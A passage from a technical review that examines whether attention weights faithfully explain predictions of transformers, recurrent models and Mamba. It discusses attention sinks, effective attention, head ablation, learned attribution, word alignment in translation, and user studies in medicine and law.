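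Rollout and flow also give the same map no matter which class is being explained. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proposes a class-specific method that combines relevance propagation with gradients for every head and removes negative contributions. It also notes that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and used no benchmark whose correct answers were independent of the model.

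### Weights and vector lengths

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, brought the attended vectors back into the analysis. A head computes its output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j),$$

where $f$ converts the vector at position $j$ into what the head adds to the output. They proposed measuring the length of each term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a converted vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. Another with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1 adds 0.2, more than twice as much.

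The length of the converted vectors that attention weights multiply matters most for tokens that carry little meaning. Earlier researchers had found that many BERT heads give very high weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. On 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's converted vectors were shorter where its weights were higher. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The short vectors largely cancel out the large weights, which supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to add.

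BERT also discounts common words, which an attention map cannot show. Rarer words in BERT's training data tended to have longer converted vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06). In a translation model, vector lengths gave better word alignments than attention weights did.

Vector length still does not measure effect on the prediction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. Length also has no sign, so contributions of −1.20 and +1.20 in the toy classifier would count as equal.

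### Different weights with identical outputs

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output does not always determine its weights. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens and the head's value vectors have length $d_v$. The output at one position is $\alpha T$, where $\alpha$ is a row of $n$ weights and $T$ has one row for each token's converted vector. At most $d_v$ rows of $T$ can be independent. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows are combinations of others, and weight can move between them without changing the total. Since the new weights must also sum to 1, there are at least

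$$n - d_v - 1$$

independent directions in which they can move. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough move never produces a negative one. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, and a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions.

For example, if three tokens have scalar values 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give a weighted average of 2, although the first set gives the middle token the most weight and the second gives it the least.

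This is a stronger kind of equality than Jain and Wallace had tested, because the layer's output and everything the model computes afterwards are identical. But the proof does not guarantee that the alternative maps look very different, and weights close to zero can limit how much they differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to freely chosen weights also applies here, since the model would not necessarily compute the alternatives. Brunner and colleagues considered only the step that averages the vectors. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the step that computes the weights also matters, and that the size of the key vectors affects whether the weights are identifiable.

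As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest effective attention. In the three-token example, both maps have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so it is harder to interpret as a share. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines a version that remains a probability distribution. In BERT, effective and raw attention are the same for texts shorter than 64 tokens and differ more as texts get longer. Effective attention lacks the peak on separators that raw attention has in the middle layers, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' result.

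### Attention sinks

BERT's separators are attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of what the text is about. In language models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a beginning-of-sequence marker. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention on average across all layers and 83 percent in one layer.

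The usual explanation for attention sinks starts from softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is a convenient place. Models that generate text use causal masking, which prevents a position from attending to later ones. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later position can therefore attend to the first token, while the first token's own vector never takes in information from any other. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they keep a deep model from mixing information across tokens too much.

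Experiments support the idea that an attention sink need not carry information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes models with an extra learned key in each head whose value was fixed at zero, so that attention to it added nothing. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the models performed about as well as before. In ordinary models, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sink tokens make almost the same contribution within a head at every position. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis which found that sinks also encode information about the whole input, and that this information affects what the model generates.

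Sinks make attention weights misleading when taken at face value, even if the weights are accurate. A map that includes the first token makes a meaningless marker look like the main reason for the answer. If a researcher leaves the marker out and rescales the remaining weights, an idle head can seem selective. For example, in a layer that sends 83 percent of its attention to the marker, a word with 5 percent would appear to have 29 percent after rescaling.

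Rollout compounds the problem across layers. If every position sent 46.7 percent of its attention to the first token in each of 12 layers, rollout would assign that token about 96 percent of the total. Abnar and Zuidema tested encoders without causal masking and warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in models with causal masking.

The result of erasing the sink is also hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, found that a model processing a continuous stream of text breaks down when the first few tokens are dropped from its memory. A deletion test would therefore rate the marker as highly important, but the model needing it to work at all does not make it evidence for one answer over another.

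### Redirecting attention and removing heads

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, July 2026) tested whether changing attention in language models changes their behaviour. Dangal and Shakya started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help carry information across a clause, so more attention to these function tokens should help a model use earlier context. They added a fixed bonus to the raw attention score of every function token, in all heads and layers of four models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

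With the largest bonus, the average attention weight on function tokens at a distance of five tokens rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

| Model | Effect on the loss of predictive power with distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5.0 points, in two runs |
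| OPT-1.3B | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |

Adding new function tokens worked better than adding attention to existing ones. Predictions worsened less when Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at likely clause boundaries than when they inserted random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with random words. They concluded that function tokens help because of what the model computes in their hidden states, not because of how much attention they receive, and that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

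The experiment supports this only in part. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that attention increased at a distance of five tokens, but not at 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of a benefit matters most. An attention sink could have absorbed the bonus at those longer distances. Applying the same bonus to every head may also have helped heads that benefit from attending to a preposition while disrupting others. The comma experiment is also confounded, because it inserted the random words at random positions instead of at clause boundaries.

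The other evidence is a retrieval test in which a model read four facts about invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. Guessing at random would succeed about 25 percent of the time.

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Correct at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The model that kept more of its attention at a distance also retrieved more facts, so the difference between LLaMA and OPT fits what the fall in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya write that it runs against that prediction. However, a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways cannot establish a cause. Within LLaMA and OPT, accuracy rose with distance while attention fell. This counts against a simple link, although the longer distances also changed the spacing between the facts.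 The study establishes that giving function tokens more attention across the board does not reliably improve these models, which is a narrower finding than its conclusion.

Removing a whole head is a more targeted test. Researchers set the head's output to zero, or to its average value so that the input to later layers is less unusual, and measure the change in performance. In 2019 Michel and colleagues did this for each of BERT's 144 heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that most of the heads made little difference on their own, and that those with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important. It also describes later work that suppressed toxic output by changing selected heads, which is good evidence that those heads affect behaviour.

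A small effect does not prove that a head does nothing, because another head may do the same job. The test also measures the effect of the head, not the effect of the tokens it attends to. For example, the bracket-counting head in the weight-sparse transformers affects the output even though its attention map singles out no token.

Neither an attention map nor a removal test explains why a head attends where it does. The raw score is a dot product of a query and a key, so if each is a sum of separate signals, the score splits into one term for each pairing of a query signal with a key signal. For the head that found the opening quotation mark, a large term should come from the signal for quotation marks. Researchers at Anthropic used this kind of decomposition in 2025 to trace the causes of attention patterns. It accounts for the raw score, but the final attention weight also depends on the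 scores of all the other positions, because softmax normalizes across them.

### Attention as one ingredient

Since some heads are informative and others are not, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained a method to tell them apart. The method, AT2, estimates how much each source, such as a sentence in a document, influenced a passage that the model generated. For source $s$ its score is

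$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the generated tokens. Each head has one learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, which is the same for every text.

Suppose one head gives two sentences attention weights of 0.30 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.40. The second sentence has the higher average, 0.21 to 0.175. Weighting the heads by learned coefficients of 1 and 0.1 instead gives scores of 0.305 and 0.06, so the first sentence ranks higher.

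To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 versions of each, with a random half of the tokens hidden in each version. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the original output changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Explaining a new output then takes less than half the time of a single run, because the model has already computed the necessary attention weights.

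AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning before answering. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. The head with the highest coefficient attended to the distances of the three field goals, while plain averaging gave its top score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Across the tests, AT2 predicted the effects of removing sources better than averaged attention or gradients did. It was about as accurate as a method that, for every output, deletes many combinations of sources and fits a new model to the results. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task.

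AT2 also helped in a practical task, answering HotpotQA questions, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant. Removing passages with low AT2 scores improved the answers more than choosing which to remove by averaged attention or by a separate set of 32 deletions for each question.

These results are the best evidence that attention in large language models contains usable information about which tokens matter. They do not show that raw attention weights are reliable, because averaged attention was sometimes very inaccurate and the improvement came from calibrating heads against interventions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the same kind of intervention for training and evaluation. They removed a source by blocking all attention to it, and attention weights are better suited to predicting the effect of that change than of others, such as rewriting a sentence to say the opposite.

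Attention weights can also be combined with gradients, which show whether increasing a weight would raise or lower the model's score for a class. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero, and averaged over layers and heads. They then used Shapley values, the game-theory method behind SHAP, to turn these numbers into a score for each token. The table shows their results for BERT with attention from the classification token, whose final vector BERT uses for its prediction.

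| Method | IMDb, comprehensiveness | IMDb, sufficiency | AG News, comprehensiveness | AG News, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Attention alone | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Attention alone easily beat random scores. Adding gradients brought it close to SHAP and required one forward and one backward pass. The Shapley formula contributed nothing to this version because the worth of a group of tokens was defined as the sum of their individual numbers, so the formula returned those same numbers, up to a scaling factor. The formula did affect the results in versions that used attention between all pairs of words, but these scored lower, with a comprehensiveness of 0.125 on IMDb. Setting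 negative gradients to zero also prevents any of these scores from showing evidence against the predicted class.

For image models, Eggen and colleagues combined attention with concept vectors, which represent ideas such as "striped" as directions in the model's internal space. In deeper layers, sensitivity to a concept spreads over the whole image while attention becomes more selective, so they used the attention weights to pick out the regions that matter. They acknowledge that there is no correct answer to check the result against.

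### Implicit attention in Mamba

Mamba has no attention layer, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) showed in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* that its core computation can be written as one. Starting from an empty state and applying the update $h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t$ repeatedly gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\Big) \bar{B}_j.$$

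The number $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ acts as an attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. Suppose the state is a single number, $\bar{A}$ is 0.5 at every step, $C_3$ is 1, and $\bar{B}$ is 1, −2 and 1 for the first, second and third tokens. The weights at the third position are then 0.25, −1 and 1. Unlike softmax weights, they can be negative and need not sum to 1.

The formula has the same form and the same limitation as the exact contributions in the ISAN, the recurrent network without nonlinear updates. It treats the matrices as fixed, but Mamba computes them from the input, so deleting a token would change the weights on the others. Choosing a map is also harder than in a transformer, because each channel of the hidden vector has its own set of weights. A small Mamba model for images has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads. Ali and colleagues averaged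 over the channels, which may let positive and negative weights cancel.

They adapted two methods to these weights, rollout and one that adds gradients, and tested both on image classifiers by blacking out parts of the picture. The figures are the model's accuracy in percent, averaged over removing 10 to 90 percent of the pixels.

| Method for Mamba | Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
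|---|---|---|
| Raw implicit attention | 17.3 | 34.0 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 41.9 |
| With gradients | 16.6 | 39.6 |

Rollout was the best method on one test and the worst on the other, so no single way of combining the layers was best on both. The original formula covers only Mamba's recurrent core, but *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends it to the gates and short convolution around that core, and to other recent recurrent models.

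Mamba's implicit attention also has sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token receives the largest share of this attention on average and that the effect grows with depth. Mamba has no softmax, so its sink cannot be caused by the need to make weights sum to 1. The paper attributes the sink to the first token attracting the representations of later tokens as they pass through the layers. Replacing softmax may therefore not be enough to keep a meaningless first token from dominating an attention map.

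## Which tasks and users attention maps serve

Researchers can calibrate attention heads or combine attention with gradients, but Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should use attention to explain predictions at all. In their view, such papers usually aim to tell a model developer which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, and a developer needs a faithful answer more than a convincing one. Importance scores, such as gradient times input and deletion, are designed for this purpose. They typically cover the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one point in the middle. Attention weights take slightly less computation to obtain, but a gradient needs only one more backward pass and a line of code. Bastings and Filippova conclude that for this goal and this user "there are no compelling reasons to use attention".

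### How far the argument reaches

The description of the goal fits the early papers, but not everyone who looks at attention weights. Bastings and Filippova accept that studying what attention heads do is legitimate, and that attention may suit other users with other goals. They partly infer who the user is, because they note that papers often don't say who the explanation is for. Lawyers and doctors are different users from developers, but they also need a map to be faithful if they rely on it to check a prediction.

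The claim about importance scores is the weakest part of Bastings and Filippova's argument. A method designed to measure token importance can still measure it badly, as Huang and Chan's tests on language models showed. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method and acknowledge that some are unreliable. Their argument shows that attention should not be the default, but a developer still has to find a score that works better on their model. There is good evidence that such scores exist for BiLSTM classifiers. For large language models, AT2 did better than gradients, and it is built from calibrated attention weights.

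They also concede that a list of token scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", and that people can hardly understand a deep model's prediction fully from its input tokens alone. An attention map used as a list of token scores has the same limitation. Attention can still help explain a mechanism, as it did for the head that finds an opening quotation mark, but only alongside an analysis of what the head copies.

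Bibal and colleagues reply that models learn attention anyway to improve performance, so it would be convenient if the same weights could explain them, and that the dispute has prompted researchers to make attention more faithful. These are reasons to keep working on attention, but they don't give a developer a reason to trust the attention weights of an existing model.

### Single texts, pairs of texts and translation

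Most of the evidence against attention as an explanation came from classifiers that read one text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that these were the wrong models to study because they hardly need attention. They tested recurrent models on single-text, text-pair and translation tasks, making the attention weights uniform in both training and testing or only in testing. They also shuffled the trained models' attention weights. The table gives the original score and the change in points for additive attention. Scores are accuracy, except for Multi30k, a set of English-German translations scored with BLEU.

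| Task | Original score | Uniform throughout | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentences | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

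Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention weights explain predictions in tasks that require attention. They argued that in a single-text classifier, attention acts only as a gate, so its weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. This doesn't follow, because a gate that blocks a hidden state changes what the prediction is based on.

The design of the sentence-pair models also exaggerates the contrast. In SNLI, the model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. One encoder reads each sentence, but the classifier receives only a weighted average of the premise's hidden states, so the hypothesis can affect the answer only by changing the weights. With uniform weights, the hypothesis has no effect, and accuracy falls to 33.9 percent, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. This drop confirms that the model needs the weights, but it doesn't show that the most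 heavily weighted premise words are the reason for the answer, because the pattern of weights must also carry information about the hypothesis, which a reader cannot decode from the colours of an attention map.

Translation is a fairer test of whether learned attention helps. With uniform weights, the decoder still receives the words it has already produced and a plain average of the source sentence. A model trained that way scored 20.9 on Multi30k, ten points below the model with learned attention, so learning where to attend helps.

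Vashishth and colleagues also state that attention correlates with importance measures on these tasks. They found that erasing the most attended item changed the output more than erasing a random one, but this is a weak test. In Jain and Wallace's direct comparison, a BiLSTM's attention agreed with gradients about as well on SNLI as on IMDb, and less well on CNN articles. Attention thus influences the output more on tasks with two texts, but it does not clearly rank tokens by importance any better.

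In transformers, the number of input texts also does not determine whether attention weights affect performance. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled BERT's attention weights, performance fell substantially even on tasks with a single text. But shuffling several layers disrupts how BERT builds every hidden state, so the drop provides little evidence about whether any one map identifies the important words.

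### Word alignment in translation

Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that importance scores do better than attention maps even in translation. Translation should be the best case for attention maps, which began as alignments between a sentence and its translation. The evidence comes from *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019), which tested both methods on sentences that people had aligned by hand. Ding, Xu and Koehn made each model produce the reference translation and linked every translated word to the source word with the highest score.

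The measure is the alignment error rate. If $A$ is the set of links a method proposes, $S$ the links annotators consider sure, and $P$ the links they consider at least possible, then

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}.$$

With four proposed links and four sure ones, three matches and one plain mistake give an error rate of 25 percent.

Ding and colleagues also objected to attention on conceptual grounds. The model computes attention weights before it chooses the next word, so the map would be the same whichever word it chose, whereas a gradient is computed for a particular output word.

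Their results support importance scores only when computed with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the embeddings and averages the gradients over the noisy copies (30 in this case). Plain gradient times input had a higher error rate than attention in the LSTM (38.6 against 36.9 percent on German and English) and did far worse in the transformer. Averaging attention over noisy copies usually made it worse, so smoothing alone does not explain the improvement in importance scores.

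Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, replied that researchers had been reading attention one step too early. When a transformer is choosing a word, its decoder has received only the previous word as input. At the next step the chosen word is the input, so the decoder's query can represent it. They therefore took the weights from that later step. To select layers without hand-made alignments, they found the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best between models translating in opposite directions.

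The table gives error rates in percent for transformers, after combining both directions of translation. The figures for the final layer and for plain gradients are from Ding and colleagues, and the rest are from Chen and colleagues. GIZA++ is a statistical alignment program that does not use a translation network.

| Method | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
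| Attention, final layer | 42.3 | 33.8 | 43.3 |
| Gradient times input | 77.4 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| Attention, second-to-last layer | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| Attention one step later, selected layer | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| GIZA++ | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 |

Attention from the second-to-last layer was about as accurate as SmoothGrad, and attention from the later step was 8.7 to 11.1 points better. It also takes much less computation. But accuracy depends heavily on the layer. When Chen and colleagues averaged the later step's weights over all layers, the error rate rose to between 45.5 and 65.3 percent.

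Attention is therefore a good tool for users who want to know which source word a translated word corresponds to. Chen and colleagues also used their alignments to help a translation system insert dictionary terms, which worked better than using ordinary attention alignments.

A good alignment still doesn't explain why the model chose a word. The weights from the later step cannot have caused the choice, since the model computes them after making it. Human alignments are also an imperfect standard for importance scores. A model may rightly rely on the following noun when it chooses a French article, and a score that reflects this could count as an error. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against benchmarking importance scores on word alignment because the correct alignment is often ambiguous. They suggest tasks with clearer answers, such as matching a verb to its subject.

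### Studies with people

Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators whether the three words with the highest attention weights were relevant to a model's prediction. For each of two tasks, the annotators judged 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. They agreed closely with one another.

| Task and weights | Top words judged relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
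| IMDb, original | 84% | 91% |
| IMDb, shuffled | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI questions, original | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI questions, shuffled | 22% | 24% |

The bAbI dataset contains simple questions about short stories. Annotators found the original weights sensible on both bAbI and IMDb, but shuffling the weights ruined the answers on bAbI and hardly affected accuracy on IMDb. The annotators' approval of the IMDb maps therefore indicated almost nothing about how much the model depended on the weights.

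*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) examines whether people prefer attention trained to match human judgement. It compares two convolutional classifiers of film reviews that weight whole sentences. One learned its weights only from the reviews' labels, while the other also learned from sentences that people had marked as evidence. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review, each with three highlighted sentences, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification.

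Across 166 reviews, the workers preferred the supervised weights in 43 percent of cases and the ordinary ones in 20 percent, and rated them equal in the rest. In a separate comparison, they preferred ordinary attention in 57 percent of cases and random sentences in 16 percent. Bastings and Filippova cite this study by Strout and colleagues as showing that supervised attention helps people complete a task faster, but the study measured preference and did not time the workers.

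This preference is expected, because the supervised model had learned to highlight the kind of sentence people mark. The supervised model was also slightly more accurate, at 90 percent against 88.5 percent, though these figures are for the best of several training runs. Strout and colleagues did not remove the highlighted sentences to see whether the predictions changed, so the study does not establish whether the highlights are faithful to how the model made its predictions.

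The workers saw only reviews that both models had classified correctly, but a person checking a model most needs help when it is wrong. In the few reviews that both models misclassified, Strout and colleagues noticed that the supervised model tended to highlight sentences supporting its mistake, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences supporting the correct label. If that pattern held in a larger sample, the maps people prefer would make errors harder to notice.

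Some attention maps can hide the words a model relies on, which makes them worse than no map for an auditor. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The models kept using those words, but the words disappeared from the maps, and people who saw the maps wrongly believed that the models were unbiased.

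A later study, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), measured what people learned from explanations rather than which ones they liked. It divided 180 people with no background in computer vision into nine groups and showed each group an image classifier's predictions for photographs of birds. Eight groups also saw explanations, each from a different method. The participants then predicted which images the classifier would get right. Five of the methods produced highlighted maps, which gave no significant advantage over no explanation. The other three methods, which used named concepts or showed what would have to change for a different answer, worked better. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average ratings for usefulness were 1.5 to 2.1 for the maps and 6.1 to 7.4 for the other three methods.

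The title does not match the experiment, because none of the five maps showed attention weights. They came from LIME, LRP, SmoothGrad and two methods that locate the image regions behind a class. Bastings and Filippova would use several of these importance scores instead of attention, so the result is evidence against those scores as explanations for non-experts looking at images. Akula and Zhu assumed that the maps were faithful without testing this. Even a faithful map may not help a person predict when a model will fail.

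### Current use in multimodal models, medicine and law

Researchers still use attention as an explanation despite the dispute. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research from January 2020 to January 2024 on models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. It found that attention was the most common basis for explanations. That does not establish that attention explains these models well, and the review found that the methods for evaluating explanations were "largely non-systematic". Most of the work examined attention within one kind of input, and less of it examined the layers that connect different kinds of input or the connections that bypass attention. If a model answers a question about a photograph, a map of attention between the words of the question cannot show how the photograph affected the answer.

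In medicine, the usefulness of an attention map can depend on the doctor's question. In the diabetes task from the original dispute, attention was hard to change without also changing the prediction when the model predicted diabetes, but not when it predicted no diabetes. A map is therefore a better guide to why the model flagged the disease than to why it ruled it out. Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the maps with doctors, so their experiments do not show whether the maps would improve diagnosis.

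Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) defend attention more directly in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, which describes a model for lawyers that reads the facts of a case and predicts which statutes apply. Each statute has three attention heads, which use the statute's text as their query and weight the sentences of the case. The explanation is the top sentence from each head, at most three sentences in total. For the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights, one explanation was a sentence alleging that officers had repeatedly mentioned the applicant's Roma origin.

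This design avoids one of the main objections to attention maps, because a pretrained model encodes every sentence separately and no sentence's vector contains information from another. Deleting a sentence from the case therefore has the same effect as setting its attention weights to zero and rescaling the others. The weights still differ from each sentence's contribution to the prediction, because further layers process the weighted averages.

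Pawar and colleagues accept that researchers dispute whether attention explains predictions, but they believe their model's attention weights are useful. To test this, they removed the sentences given as the explanation and checked whether the model still predicted the statute. They then gave the model only those sentences and checked again.

| Cases | Average sentences per case | Prediction lost without the explanation | Prediction kept with only the explanation |
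|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 statutes | 57 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 72 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

For the Indian cases, removing at most three sentences lost 43 percent of predictions, which suggests that those sentences often matter. For the European cases, the highlighted sentences were usually enough to preserve the prediction but seldom necessary for it. Pawar and colleagues suggest this is because long case descriptions repeat the same facts. That is plausible, but the attention weights might also be spread over many sentences. They did not repeat the test with sentences chosen at random or by gradients. Three random sentences might also preserve many predictions when there are only ten articles to choose from. The results support the claim that the highlighted sentences carry relevant evidence, but they don't show that attention selects it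 better than another method would.

Pawar and colleagues also hope that lawyers will discard a predicted statute if its explanation makes no sense. This use matters because about 55 percent of the statutes the model predicted for Indian cases were wrong. The deletion test cannot show whether lawyers would catch these errors, since it counts correct and incorrect predictions alike. The only people who rated explanations were the researchers themselves, and they rated only those that two language models wrote for correct predictions. A test of the intended use would need to show lawyers the highlighted sentences for both right and wrong predictions and have them decide which statutes to keep.
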